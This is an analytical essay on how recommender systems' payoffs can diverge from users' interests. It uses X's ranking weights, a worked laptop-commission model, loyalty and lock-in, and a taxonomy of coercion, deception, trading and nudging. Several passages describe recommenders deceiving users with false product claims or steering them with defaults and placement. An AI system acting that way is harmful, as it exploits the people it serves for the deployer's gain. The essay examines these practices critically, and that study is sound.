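# When a recommender's payoff depends on its users' choices: conflicts between deployers and users

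## Recommenders, their deployers and their users

A recommender is a system that selects, orders or presents options to a person. Examples include social media feeds, product rankings in online shops and chatbots that suggest which headphones to buy. Each recommender has a deployer, which is the company, owner or client whose goals it serves. People use recommenders because catalogues are too long to read through, and deployers run them because certain choices by users bring them money, attention or changed opinions.

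Suppose a woman who has watched woodworking clips before opens Facebook Reels, Meta's feed of short videos, while she waits for a bus. The feed offers her a three-minute clip about repairing an old chair, and she watches it to the end. She has been entertained without having to search for anything. Meta has gained her attention, which it sells to advertisers, and a record that she finished the clip.

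Meta and the user both benefited, but this was not guaranteed, because the clip that earns Meta the most may not be the one she would be glad to have watched.

### How a recommender picks what to show

Most large recommenders work as a funnel, narrowing many candidates to a few in stages. X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest big platform to describe because it has published much of its code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced the 2025 version and found that the system starts by collecting about 1,700 candidate posts each time a user opens the default feed, For You. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the system finds the rest by modelling what the user tends to respond to. Other platforms start with more candidates. *UniRec* (2026), a paper on ranking methods, describes a funnel at the Chinese video company Kuaishou that cuts 8,000 candidates to 3,000, then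 to 500, 100, 10 and finally 6.

The system then predicts what the user will do with each candidate. X (2026) lists fifteen such predictions in the notes that accompany its code. They include liking, replying, reposting, lingering on a post and following its author, as well as blocking the author or reporting the post. The model bases these predictions on the user's history of such actions.

A score turns the predictions into a ranking. X multiplies the probability of each action by a weight and adds up the results:

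Score = Σ weightₖ × P(actionₖ)

The formula combines the estimated probability of each reaction with a weight, which is positive for likes and reposts and negative for blocks and reports. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) distinguish estimating the probabilities, which is forecasting, from setting the weights, which is the platform's judgement of how much each reaction is worth. In the code that X released in 2023, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. X reduced the weight of a reply to 5.0 in the weights it published in August 2026.

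That judgement can change which post ranks higher. In an invented example, post A has a 2% chance of drawing a reply from the user, a 1% chance of a repost and a 10% chance of a like, while for post B the chances are 0.5%, 4% and 30%. Under the 2023 weights, A scores 0.33 and B about 0.26, so A ranks higher. If the deployer lowered the reply weight to 5.0 and kept the other two the same, A would score 0.16 and B about 0.22, so B would rank higher even though nothing about the user or the posts had changed.

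Filters remove posts that are too old, already seen by the user or flagged as unsafe by the platform, and a last step mixes in adverts. Business goals can influence what users see at this late stage as well as through the weights. *E2E-GRec* (2025), an engineering paper, describes a typical industrial design in which the ranking stage optimizes for clicks or viewing time and a final re-ranking stage adds objectives such as diversity, fairness and monetization.

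The user then taps, scrolls past, watches or leaves. The system logs her response and uses it in the next round of predictions.

Outsiders can check only part of this. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where X's 2025 code depends on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release, and the components that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. X's August 2026 release filled some of the gap by including the weights. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X still held back the systems that use Grok, its language model, to predict whether a post breaks the rules. Few other platforms have published anything comparable, so researchers mostly infer what a recommender does from what it shows.

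### Utility and expected utility

X's score is a version of an older idea from decision theory. Utility is a number that expresses how good an outcome is by the chooser's own goals. Choosers rarely know which outcome they will get, so they weigh each possible outcome by its probability, and the sum is the expected utility of an action. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, write it like this:

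EU(a, sᵢ) = Σⱼ P(sⱼ | a, sᵢ) × U(a, sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the present situation, a is an action the chooser could take, and each sⱼ is a situation that might follow. P is the probability that sⱼ follows if the chooser does a, and U is the value of that result. The chooser works out the sum for every available action and takes the one with the highest total.

For a recommender, an action is showing an item, the possible results are the user's responses, and U is the deployer's payoff. Suppose a video site can show a user either a cooking lesson or a celebrity clip. The site earns 2 cents from adverts if she watches the lesson, 5 cents if she watches the clip, and nothing if she doesn't watch the video it shows. She will watch the lesson with probability 0.6 and the clip with probability 0.3, so the lesson has an expected utility of 1.2 cents and the clip 1.5 cents. The site therefore shows the clip,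 even though she is twice as likely to watch the lesson.

(X's score has the same shape, with the weights in the place of U. A user can like a post and also reply to it, so the probabilities do not sum to one, but expected values add up all the same.)

The formula separates beliefs from goals, and in practice the two can come from different sources. The designer chooses the utility function and keeps it fixed. The beliefs about what users will do can come from the designer, from experiments that show different versions to different groups of users, or from machine learning on past behaviour. So a recommender can get steadily better at predicting what users will do while the goal its deployer set stays the same.

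No real system evaluates every possible outcome. Many learning systems directly estimate which action tends to work best, without listing the consequences. People also take shortcuts because they lack time, memory and information, a condition the economist Herbert Simon called bounded rationality. Recommenders are useful mainly because of these limits, since nobody can compare ten thousand videos. The same limits give whoever arranges the options some power over what people choose.

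### Clicks in place of questions

A recommender cannot measure how much an item benefited its user, so it optimises a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for that benefit. A common proxy is click-through rate, the number of clicks on an item divided by the number of times it was shown. A headline shown 1,000 times and clicked 30 times has a rate of 3%. Recorded user behaviour such as clicks, watch time, replies and shares is called engagement.

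Deployers treat a click both as a sign that the item was relevant to the user and as a contribution to revenue. Burr and colleagues point out that the same system can be described as maximising either relevance or click-through rate. They add that the technical literature often conflates these two goals, which do not always coincide. For example, a misleading headline raises click-through rate but is of no use to the reader.

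Most of these signals are implicit feedback, which is behaviour that the system treats as approval although the user never gave a verdict. A star rating, by contrast, is explicit feedback. Implicit feedback can be weak evidence of approval. *Trading Engagement for Sustainability* (2026), a study of shopping recommendations, treats even a product review as implicit feedback. A review shows that the user had some involvement with the product, but does not prove that she bought or liked it.

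Some deployers ask users what they want, but questions interrupt people and few answer them, whereas every session produces behavioural data with almost no extra effort. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a one-question survey, shown in a random share of viewing sessions, that asks users to rate how well a video matches their interests on a scale of one to five. The survey collects thousands of answers a day, but Meta still calls the data "extremely sparse".

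Behaviour also appeals to the deployer, who earns from it. If past clicks predict future clicks, the system can do its job without anyone establishing whether the clicks express what people want.

Meta's survey gives some idea of what this leaves out. When Meta compared the answers with the rules of thumb it had been using to infer interests, the rules had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that fewer than half of the videos they marked as a match for the viewer were a match by the viewer's own account. Meta then trained a small model to predict survey answers, with the ranking system's existing predictions among its inputs, and precision rose to 63.2%. The ranking now uses that model's output as one of its inputs, giving a modest boost to videos that viewers would probably rate highly. These are Meta's figures about its own product, and nobody outside the company has checked them. The 48.3% figure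 is easier to believe, since Meta had little reason to understate how well its old rules worked. Meta also judged the new model by whether users came back more often, so it adopted the survey answers for improving a measure it already cared about.

### The loop between system and user

Burr and two colleagues at the University of Bristol built these parts into a general model of what they call an intelligent software agent. This is any program that one can describe as having a model of its environment, using that model to act towards its goals, and gathering information to update it. The definition doesn't require awareness or intention. In the cases they study, the environment includes a person, and the program's reward depends on what that person does. A recommender fits this description, as does a video game that adapts to its player or a fitness tracker that prompts its wearer to go for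 a walk.

The interaction runs in a loop:

1. The system acts. It picks which items to show, and perhaps also the prices, the layout, the order or the timing.
2. The user chooses. Her choice reveals something about what she knows and likes, and it fixes the reward that the system receives for its action.
3. The cycle repeats, and the system adjusts its model in the light of what happened.

The rest of the model follows from the recommender's reward depending on the user's choice. A library catalogue that earned the same whatever its readers borrowed would gain nothing by promoting one book over another. When the reward depends on the choice, the system gains by steering, which means selecting what to show, or how to show it, to make a particular choice more likely. It might make the user a good offer, play on a habit, deceive her or restrict her options. Steering can always fail because the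 system only predicts how the user will respond, and Burr and colleagues describe it as betting on the outcome. The user can also ignore the recommendation or leave, and the deployer normally loses when she does.

Burr and colleagues conclude that the system "might effectively be collaborating or competing with its human user", depending on how their goals relate, with many degrees in between. They give two examples of a deployer's goals: raising a company's revenue and spreading a political message. Both goals are compatible with the user's benefit but don't include it. A bookshop can make money by finding people books they love, and a campaign can tell voters something true that they wanted to know. But the system may build a detailed model of what the user wants and still use it only to raise the deployer's payoff, so she benefits when helping her happens to raise that payoff.

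### What counts as the user's interests

Anyone who claims that a recommender works against its user needs an account of what is good for the user, and the 2018 model omits one by design. It uses "utility" in the neutral sense of decision theory, without assuming any ethical theory. There are at least four possible readings of what is good for the user, and they can easily differ. For example, the Reels viewer from earlier meant to stop at eleven on a weeknight and is still watching at twenty past midnight.

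The interpretation closest to the data equates a user's interests with whatever she picks at each moment. If she swiped to the next clip, she wanted the next clip. Economists have a respectable version of this view, the theory of revealed preference, which Burr and colleagues trace to Paul Samuelson's work of 1938. However, using it to judge recommenders decides in advance whether they serve their users. If every choice is good for the person who makes it, a system that raises clicks can hardly work against anyone unless it lies about where the link leads.

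Her stated preference is what she says when asked. For example, she might rate the last clip two out of five or say she would like to see fewer like it. Asking can reveal disagreements that don't show up in clicks, but the answer depends heavily on the question. Meta's survey has viewers rate how well a video matches their interests, so she could give a clip on dovetail joints a five even if she would rather be asleep.

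Her considered preference is what she would endorse after thinking it over, with accurate information and without the next clip already playing. She would probably endorse the plan to stop at eleven, but she might not if the day had been miserable and the clips were the best part of it.

A user's long-run well-being is how her life goes over months and years, in sleep, health, work and friendships, whatever she thinks about it. She can be wrong about how well her life is going, and this standard allows for that. But it also gives a company or a regulator grounds to overrule her based on a theory of the good life that she may not share.

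Below, "the user's interests" means the user's considered preference. Under this definition, a recommender can fail someone who keeps clicking, and the user is the one who judges whether it has. However, logs don't record considered preferences, and neither clicks nor survey answers are very good evidence of them. Burr and colleagues also raise the harder doubt that some users may have no real goal or intention for a system to find. Someone who opens a feed with nothing particular in mind may not decide until the next morning whether the evening was well spent.

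## When the two sides cooperate and when they compete

A shop earns a commission when a user buys a laptop, but the user has to use it, so the two may prefer different laptops. A small model with one payoff for each side shows when their preferences agree and what the shop gains by steering the user when they do not.

### Two payoffs and one set of probabilities

For every choice c that the user might make, let D(c) be the deployer's payoff and U(c) the value of that choice to her, judged by her considered preference. Buying nothing and leaving count as choices too. The recommender takes an action a, such as showing a particular product, and P(c | a) is the probability that she then chooses c. By the expected-utility rule, the recommender picks the action with the highest value of

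Deployer's expected payoff = Σ P(c | a) × D(c)

and that same action gives the user

User's expected value = Σ P(c | a) × U(c)

Both sums run over the same choices with the same probabilities. They differ only in D and U.

The user's loss is the expected value to her of the best available action minus the expected value to her of the action the recommender took. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, call nearly the same quantity "regret". They study recommendations for outings, where a bad recommendation wastes time and fuel as well as money. In one of their examples, a user crosses town in heavy traffic to a highly rated restaurant and leaves wishing she had gone to a nearby café.

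They separate two ways such a tip can fail. The outing may leave her worse off than staying in, or it may be pleasant enough but worse than something else she could have done. To guard against the first, they propose that the system recommend an outing only if the probability that its benefits cover its costs is high enough. To guard against the second, they propose that it do so only if the expected regret is low enough. If no option passes, the system recommends nothing and lets her choose.

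### Three laptops

Suppose an online shop can show a user one of three laptops. All amounts are in the same unit of money, and each laptop's worth to her is its value minus its price. A is worth 10 to her, B is worth 7 and C is worth 2. The makers pay the shop a commission of 1 for selling A, 4 for B and 6 for C. If she turns the offer down, she takes her outside option of keeping her old machine or buying elsewhere, which is worth 3 to her and nothing to the shop.

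| Laptop shown | Worth to the user | Commission | Chance she accepts | Shop's expected revenue | User's expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9.3 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 5.8 |
| C | 2 | 6 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.8 |

The last column includes the outside option. If the shop shows A, for instance, she gets 10 with probability 0.9 and 3 with probability 0.1, an average of 9.3.

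The shop shows B, because 2.8 is the highest revenue. The user expects 5.8 and could have had 9.3, so her loss is 3.5.

Whether the shop has harmed her depends on the comparison. B is clearly better than the 3 she would have had without any recommender, but well short of what the shop could have given her with no extra effort. Uğurel and Yabe are not quite consistent about which comparison should count. They describe regret in words as a shortfall against what the user would have found on her own, but their formula compares the recommendation with the best option in the whole set, whether or not she would have found it. Both comparisons are useful, and the difference matters later because the pressures on a shop to behave well prevent one kind of harm much more effectively than the other.

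Although the commissions are invented, the practice of ranking by commission is real. *Beyond Personalization* (2019), a set of research directions for systems that serve several parties, describes a product ranker that scores each item for relevance, then combines that score with a term based on the logarithm of the seller's margin, using adjustable weights. *Economic Recommender Systems* (2023), a systematic review, covers many designs that use price and profit directly, and concludes that providing recommendations "almost always serves some economic goal of the organization". The review also warns that favouring profit too heavily can damage users' trust.

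### Why acceptance rates are worth changing

So far the shop has taken the acceptance rates as given, but it earns more if it can raise them. Each extra percentage point of acceptance brings in 0.01 on laptop A, 0.04 on B and 0.06 on C. Persuasion therefore earns the shop six times as much per point gained on C, the worst laptop for the user, as on A, the best.

A one-percentage-point increase in the user's probability of accepting A raises her expected payoff by 0.07, because A is worth 7 more to her than her outside option. The same increase for C lowers her expected payoff by 0.01, because C is worth 1 less. So persuasion helps her only if the product is better than her outside option.

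Now suppose that the shop finds a more flattering way to present C, which raises the probability that the user accepts it from 0.2 to 0.6, while the laptops, the commissions and her needs stay the same. C now earns the shop an average of 3.6, more than B's 2.8, so the shop shows C. The user gets 2 with probability 0.6 and 3 with probability 0.4, an average of 2.4. Her loss has grown from 3.5 to 6.9, and she would have done better with no recommender.

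The shop could also put its effort into describing A more clearly, but it has little reason to. Even if every user accepted A, the shop would earn only 1.

A fixed fee for each visitor would remove the incentive, as with the library catalogue. Equal commissions would remove the conflict over which laptop she buys, but not the conflict over whether she should buy one. With a commission of 2 on every laptop, A earns the shop 1.8, B 1.4 and C 0.4, so the shop shows A. But the shop still earns nothing if she leaves without buying. If A and B were out of stock, it would gain by selling her C, even though she would be better off buying nothing.

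### Common, mixed and opposed interests

The two sides have common interests when they rank the possible choices in the same order. *On the Pricing of Recommendations and Recommending Strategically* (Dütting, Henzinger and Weber, 2009) gives the example of a friend who recommends the laptop she believes is best for you. She earns no commission, and she is better off when you make a better choice.

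The deployer and the user have opposed interests when they rank the choices in opposite orders, as two chess players do. Their interests are mixed when they agree on how to rank some pairs of choices and disagree on others.

The laptop shop and its user have partly shared interests, even though commissions rise as the laptops' worth to the user falls, because the user can also buy nothing. Both prefer a sale of A or B to no sale, but they disagree about whether A is better than B and whether C is better than nothing. So the shop can cooperate and compete with a user on the same visit, by finding her a laptop she is glad to own while hiding a better one. I expect most commercial recommenders to be mixed in this way, because a deployer usually needs the user to accept something, and people accept good offers more readily than bad ones.

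The sizes of the payoffs matter as well as their rankings. A and B each create 11 units of value in total, so selling B instead of A moves 3 units from the user to the shop. C creates only 8, so when the shop sells C instead of B, the user loses 5, the shop gains 2, and total value falls by 3. When one side loses more than the other gains, both can benefit from a bargain. Showing B instead of A gains the shop 1.9 in expected revenue and loses the user 3.5, so both would be better off if she paid the shop 2.5 to show her A. In practice she can seldom make that offer, partly because she doesn't know that A exists.

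### The outside option as a restraint

In the example, the user's power to refuse already affects which option the recommender favors. C pays the highest commission, but at the original acceptance rates recommending B earns more, because four in five users turn C down.

If she knew exactly what each laptop was worth to her, she would always refuse C, however well the shop presented it, and always accept A or B. The shop would still show her B, because it earns 4 from B and only 1 from A, so she would get 7 instead of the 10 she would get from A. Perfect judgement would keep her from buying a laptop that leaves her worse off than buying nothing, but it wouldn't get her the best one, because she can only judge what the shop shows her.

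A better outside option raises the minimum value the shop must offer the buyer. If a rival shop offered her something worth 8, she would refuse B as well, and the first shop would have to show A to make a sale. A right to return goods has a similar effect, since it lets her go back to her outside option after trying the product. Uğurel and Yabe note that outings differ from purchases in this respect, because people can often get a refund on a purchase but can't recover an hour spent in traffic.

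### Repeat custom

A common defence of commercial recommenders is that a firm that wants loyal customers must serve their interests. On this argument, the firm's interests conflict with its users' only within a single sale and coincide over the longer term.

The laptop example can test this. Suppose a user comes back for her next purchase with probability 0.9 if the shop showed her A, 0.6 if it showed her B and 0.2 if it showed her C, and that a returning user is worth V to the shop. With the flattering presentation of C still in place, the shop compares three totals:

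- A: 0.9 + 0.9V
- B: 2.8 + 0.6V
- C: 3.6 + 0.2V

The shop does best by showing C when V is below 2, B when V is between 2 and about 6.3, and A when V is higher. The prospect of repeat custom does push the shop towards the user's interests, as the argument claims, but the push is not always strong enough. Over the wide middle range, loyalty matters enough to stop the shop from showing her the worst laptop, but the shop still shows her the second best instead of the best.

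V depends on the shop's patience and on how often people buy. Assume a returning user faces the same offer each time, and let d be today's value of one unit of money earned at her next visit. Always showing A is then worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.9d) to the shop, always showing B is worth 2.8 / (1 − 0.6d), and always showing C is worth 3.6 / (1 − 0.2d). C is the most profitable when d is below 0.5, B when d is between 0.5 and about 0.96, and A when d is higher.

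The loyalty argument is weaker for laptops because people buy them rarely. If the shop discounts future income at 10% a year and each user needs a laptop every four years, d is about 0.68 and the shop shows B. At 20% a year, d falls to 0.48 and the shop shows C. If users bought something every week, with the same return rates, d would be above 0.99 at either discount rate and the shop would show A. The argument is strongest for things that people buy often, can judge the quality of, and can easily get elsewhere, such as lunch.

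In *Balancing Consumer and Business Value of Recommender Systems*, Ghanem, Leitner and Jannach (2022) simulated a similar trade-off on a larger scale. Their model had 610 consumers, with tastes taken from real film ratings, and 9,742 films, each assigned a random profit. At each of 1,000 steps, the provider recommended ten films to every consumer, who might pay to watch one. The consumer's trust in the provider rose if the film met her expectations and fell if it didn't, and that trust determined how likely she was to pay next time.

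Ranking by profit alone did well at first, but after 1,000 steps it had earned about 26% less than ranking by consumers' tastes alone. A ranking that gave taste 90% of the weight and profit the rest earned about 20% more than ranking by taste alone, and so did one that weighted them equally. But the equal weighting left consumers' trust much lower. This resembles the middle range of the laptop example, where the provider does well over the long run while serving its users less well than it could.

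Two features of the simulation may make the loyalty argument look stronger than it is. First, the researchers assigned profits at random, so a catalogue of thousands of films always contained some that were both profitable and well liked. The provider could therefore give profit a little weight without making the recommendations much worse for the viewer. In the laptop shop, by contrast, the best-paying products are the worst ones. Second, the simulated consumers were unusually well informed. In the main runs, they were satisfied only if a film fell in the top quarter of everything they had not yet watched, a comparison that no real viewer can make.

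The size of the penalty for chasing profit is also uncertain, though the direction of the result is more convincing. Without social media, the profit-only ranking ended 26% behind the taste-only ranking. When consumers could also see one another's verdicts on social media, the gap was 8% if they relied on those verdicts slightly and 17% if they relied on them heavily.

### A recommender that uses up its users' trust

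Dütting and colleagues reached a stronger result about a recommender whose only payoff is a fixed reward for each sale. In one example, a buyer accepts the first recommendation with probability 0.5, and each refusal multiplies that probability by 0.66. Even if a single sale fully restores her trust, the recommender can expect only about five sales, however many products there are to recommend, because after each sale there is roughly a one-in-six chance that she never buys again.

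The recommender escapes this limit only if trust recovers when she doesn't recommend a product. If the probability of acceptance grows by a factor of 1.33 each time she skips a product, up to its starting level, then recommending every third product earns her income indefinitely. Recommending every second product does not, because trust falls faster than it recovers. Recommending every fourth product also earns income indefinitely, but less than recommending every third.

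So a selfish recommender has a reason to hold back. But in the model, a recommendation fails only when the buyer declines it, and a sale restores her trust even if she later regrets the purchase. The recommender therefore has no reason to avoid bad offers that people will accept, and the shop turns C into such an offer when it improves the presentation.

*Maximizing profit using recommender systems* (2009) treats trust as a limit rather than something that wears away. The vendor chooses which ratings to display to maximise expected profit while keeping the customer's trust above a fixed threshold, below which she may stop listening altogether. If more distortion always earns more profit, the vendor will distort the ratings until trust falls to the threshold.

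### Where loyalty fails to protect users

The laptop example favored the argument because its return rates fell steeply as the service got worse. Lock-in makes them fall less. If the user's warranty, files and saved details tie her to the shop, she might return with probability 0.9 after seeing A, 0.85 after B and 0.8 after C. The shop then shows C until V reaches 16, and shows A only when V is above 38. If she returns with probability 0.9 whatever she sees, the shop shows C however large V is.

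A high return rate is therefore poor evidence of good service. The shop's incentive to serve customers well depends on how much good service raises that rate. Comparing return rates under two rankings, as Meta did with its survey-trained model, is more informative, although people also come back out of habit.

Losses that users cannot see weaken the restraint in a different way. A user who buys B gets a laptop worth 7 to her, when she would otherwise have had 3. She never saw A, so she has no reason to be angry. If she returned with probability 0.88 after B, against 0.9 after A, the shop would prefer to recommend B until V reached 95. The shop's need to keep users loyal protects them fairly well from recommendations that leave them worse off than before, provided they notice. It protects them much less from getting the second-best option, because they would have to know about the alternatives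 to notice, and they usually learn about those from the recommender.

Competition between platforms may not solve this, even though rivals could show her what she was missing. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) models a software assistant that collects offers from several platforms and picks one for its user. Each platform can exaggerate how well its item fits her, and the assistant learns the true value only of the item she consumes. If the assistant keeps no record of past exaggeration, there is an equilibrium in which every platform claims a perfect fit. The claims then carry no information, and the assistant can only pick at random. This happens even though platforms in the model earn more when the chosen item is worth more to the user, which aligns their interests with hers more closely than the laptop shop's commissions do.

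The assistant can help correct for exaggeration by recording how much each platform exaggerates and subtracting the usual amount from that platform's next claim. This works if the platform exaggerates by a fairly steady amount, but it takes time. The number of interactions needed for Zheng and colleagues' guarantee grows in proportion to the number of platforms. In one of their cases, the user's original platform offers items worth 0.5, one newcomer offers items worth 1, and all the others offer items worth nothing. With 20 platforms, all claiming a perfect fit, their result implies that she gets at most 0.15 on average over the first ten interactions, less than the 0.5 she would have got by staying with her original platform. In their test built from Amazon data, the record corrected some of the exaggeration, but users still got less on average than their original platform would have given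 them.

Short horizons are the most familiar weakness. *Price and Profit Awareness in Recommender Systems* (2017) reports a field study in which Panniello and colleagues emailed recommendations to customers. Recommendations that balanced relevance against profit earned more than a simple ranking by content, and those that aimed purely at profit did not immediately lower customers' trust. If trust responds slowly, a manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's revenue will see the gain from C and may have left the job before customers leave.

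A shop can also have a short horizon because customers are easy to replace. If spending 1.5 units on advertising reliably brings in an equally good new user, losing a user costs the shop at most 1.5. That is below the threshold of 2, so the shop shows C even if each user would have spent a great deal over her lifetime.

### Users whose interests conflict with each other

The discussion so far has assumed one user at a time. Many recommenders serve several people at once, and even a deployer with no interests of its own cannot then match its payoff to every user's.

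A ride-hailing app, for example, serves both a passenger and a driver. Suppose the passenger would pay up to 20 for a trip and the driver would accept at least 12. Both gain from the trip at any fare in between. At a fare of f, the passenger gains 20 − f and the driver gains f − 12, so changing the fare benefits one only by taking the same amount from the other. An app that maximized the passenger's gain would set the fare at 12, and one that maximized the driver's gain would set it at 20.

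Adding the two gains together doesn't settle the matter, because the total is 8 at every fare. If the app gives the passenger's gain slightly more weight than the driver's, the weighted total is highest at 12. If it gives the driver slightly more, the best fare jumps to 20. Better data about what each of them wants would not help to choose the weights. (A real app usually also takes a share of the fare, which gives it a reason of its own to prefer a high one.)

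Principled rules for dividing a gain give different results. Dütting and colleagues studied how a seller should share the extra profit from recommendations with the people who make them. If a product has a margin of 100, and one recommender raises the chance of a sale by 40 percentage points and another by 2, the extra expected profit is 42. The Nash bargaining solution, in their setting, divides it equally, so the seller and the two recommenders get 14 each. The Shapley value, which pays each party according to its average contribution, gives 20 to the first recommender, 1 to the second and 21 to the seller. Dütting and colleagues consider the equal division unfair here, and many people would agree, but the weaker recommender might not, since it pays them 14 instead of 1.

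Users can also slow each other down. In Uğurel and Yabe's simulation, everyone travels by car and the roads get congested, so each user's travel time depends on where the system has sent the others. If it sends many users to the restaurant that would be best for each of them individually, the traffic may make it a bad choice for all of them.

Sellers and creators also have a stake in the recommendations, since they want to be seen. In *Breaking User-Centric Agency*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a recommender with separate utility functions for users, items and the platform. A language model writes a pitch for each item, tailored to the user, so it might describe the same CD player to a musician by its sound quality and to a pensioner by its simple controls. A second stage re-ranks the list, balancing relevance to the user, the clicks each item is likely to get in its position, and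 a measure of whether groups of items get a fair share of exposure.

On four public datasets, the system improved accuracy, fairness and the items' utility compared with earlier methods, although the gain in accuracy was statistically significant on only three. These goals can therefore be compatible to some extent. But the design defines the user's utility as a relevance score from a language model and the platform's utility as fair exposure. It has no term for revenue, so the tests leave out the kind of conflict that arises in the laptop shop. Gong and colleagues also leave the platform in control of exposure because, they argue, items bidding for their own visibility would have a reason to exaggerate. The platform therefore decides how much relevance a buyer should give up so that a little-known seller can be seen.

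## Four ways a recommender can influence a choice

The laptop shop tripled the acceptance rate for C, the worst laptop, by presenting it more flatteringly, perhaps with a better photograph, a false claim about battery life or a basket with C already in it. Burr and colleagues sort such methods by the part of the user's decision they affect. Coercion removes some of her options or attaches conditions to them, while deception gives her false beliefs about them. They call everything else persuasion, which they divide into trading and nudging. Trading offers her something she values, and nudging works through habits and mental shortcuts without misstating anything.

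The table applies each method to the shop, which starts by showing B.

| Method | What the shop does | Shop's expected revenue | User's expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Shows B | 2.8 | 5.8 |
| Coercion | Makes her watch a promotional video before she can see B | 3.1 | 5.3 |
| Deception | Shows C and lies about its battery life | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Trading | Shows B with 1 off the price | 2.85 | 7.75 |
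| Nudging | Shows C, already in her basket | 3.6 | 2.4 |

These numbers are based on the following assumptions. The video earns the shop 0.3 and lowers her payoff by 0.5 by wasting her time. The lie and the pre-filled basket each raise acceptance of C to 0.6. The discount comes out of the shop's commission and raises acceptance of B from 0.7 to 0.95.

### Coercion

A coercive recommender changes what the user can choose without changing her beliefs or judgement. Burr and colleagues describe a promotional video that she can't skip as a mild form of coercion. Another example is a service that requires personal data before it lets her in, which removes the option she would have preferred, using the service without that condition.

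Her outside option limits how large a loss the shop can impose on her. She expects 5.8 if she stays and 3 if she leaves, so she will put up with any loss smaller than 2.8. If leaving were worth only 1 to her, she would expect 5.2 from B at the same acceptance rate, and the shop could impose a loss of up to 4.2.

It can be hard to tell whether terms of service are coercive. Burr and colleagues discuss a German antitrust case, reported in 2017, over whether Facebook used its popularity to coerce people into accepting its terms on data collection. Regulators considered whether exploiting people's fear of social isolation was a form of extortion, or whether the data collection was simply a condition of a service that anyone could turn down. Users could refuse, but someone whose friends arrange everything on Facebook gives up a lot by refusing. Whether the terms are coercive depends mostly on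 what a user's life would be like without the service, so reading the terms isn't enough to tell.

Adverts raise a similar problem, because every price is a condition on access. *Social media advertising loads as prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) treats the adverts in a feed as its price, which would make them part of a trade. One test is whether the user knew about the condition beforehand and had a tolerable alternative. Someone who picks a free music service with adverts over a paid one without them has made a trade, but an unskippable video halfway through a guide to fixing a leaking pipe leaves the user much less choice.

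### Deception

A deceived user chooses sensibly given her beliefs, but those beliefs are false. If the shop claims that laptop C's battery lasts twelve hours when it lasts four, buying C may make sense given the claim and still leave her worse off. The deployer gets the sale or the click whether or not the claim is true. Clickbait misleads users about what a link leads to. Burr and colleagues also mention pop-ups that warn of a virus threat and software that turns out to be malware.

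Deception doesn't always leave the user worse off. A false claim that only two units of laptop A are left might hurry her into the best purchase available. But the shop earns very little from A, so it has little reason to make this claim.

Selective truth is harder to classify. Suppose the shop praises C's bright screen and low weight but doesn't mention the battery. Every statement is true, so this is a nudge if the test is whether the shop misrepresented the product. But the user could still form the same false belief about the battery as if the shop had lied, so it may be deception if the test is what she ends up believing. Burr and colleagues use both tests in different places. The second fits their model better, because her decision depends on her beliefs.

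### Trading

To trade, a recommender needs some idea of what the user wants. A hotel site can ask whether she cares more about location or price, a social network can infer her interests from what she reads, and the designers of a price-comparison site can assume that she wants the cheapest offer. The recommender then shows her something it expects to benefit both sides.

Trading is the cooperative case, even though the recommender values the user's gain only as a means to its own. Taking 1 off the price of B cuts the shop's commission from 4 to 3, so the shop needs an acceptance rate above about 93% to beat the 2.8 it was earning before. In the table the rate reaches 95%, and both sides gain. If the discount had raised acceptance only to 90%, the shop would have earned 2.7, a loss of 0.1, and would have dropped the offer even though the user's expected value would have risen by 1.7, from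 5.8 to 7.5.

A trade can also be lopsided. The more a deployer knows about what a service is worth to each user, the more of that value it can keep. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a field experiment with 1,810 Facebook users, who installed a browser extension that either hid nearly all adverts or replaced the microtargeted ones. Without any intervention, adverts made up about 13% of the items in a user's main feed, but the share varied widely between users. The researchers consider this variation consistent with Facebook setting a different advertising load for different people, much as an airline charges different fares. They also argue that users react more strongly to being charged money than to seeing more adverts, which helps to explain why so many platforms rely on adverts instead of fees. If Facebook shows more adverts to the people least likely to leave over them, those people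 may still be better off with Facebook than without it, but they get a worse deal than other users for the same service.

Trading can turn into any of the other three methods without anyone planning it. A news site might begin by offering articles that readers value in exchange for their clicks. Once readers depend on the site, it can attach conditions that they would have refused before. If they can't judge an article before clicking, a headline that overpromises gets as many clicks as an accurate one. And if the site tests hundreds of layouts and keeps those that get the most clicks, some will help readers find what they want and others will take advantage of them when they are tired, because click counts don't distinguish between the two.

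### Nudging

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made nudges famous in their 2008 book *Nudge*. By their definition, a nudge predictably changes people's behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing financial incentives, and people must be able to avoid it with little effort or expense. Nudges work because people mostly decide by fast habits and associations, and only sometimes by slower deliberation.

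The best-known nudge is the default, an option that takes effect unless the user chooses another. Others include reminders, a mention of what most people choose, and the order of a list. Burr and colleagues give the example of Amazon favouring the Kindle edition of a book over the paperback. A reader who wants the Kindle edition saves a click, but one who prefers the paperback and doesn't notice the default gets the wrong format.

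A nudge can raise the user's payoff, the deployer's, or both. Some fitness trackers remind the wearer to get ready for bed in time for the bedtime she has committed to. She benefits, and the company has a customer who finds the device useful. The laptop shop, however, gains most from persuading people to buy C, so if it looks for profitable nudges, it will mostly find ones that favour C.

A nudge must be "easy and cheap to avoid", which separates it from coercion. Putting C in the basket beside a clear button to remove it is a nudge, but if removing it takes four screens and a phone call, the shop is in effect penalizing refusal.

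### Position and layout

Order matters because people look at the top of a list more than at the bottom. A simple model multiplies two probabilities:

P(click) = P(user looks at the slot) × P(she clicks if she looks)

Suppose 90% of users look at the first slot, 30% look at the fifth, and 10% of the people who see a particular item click on it. The item then gets clicks from 9% of users if it is in the first slot and 3% if it is in the fifth. The shop can triple the item's clicks by moving it from the fifth slot to the first, without changing its description.

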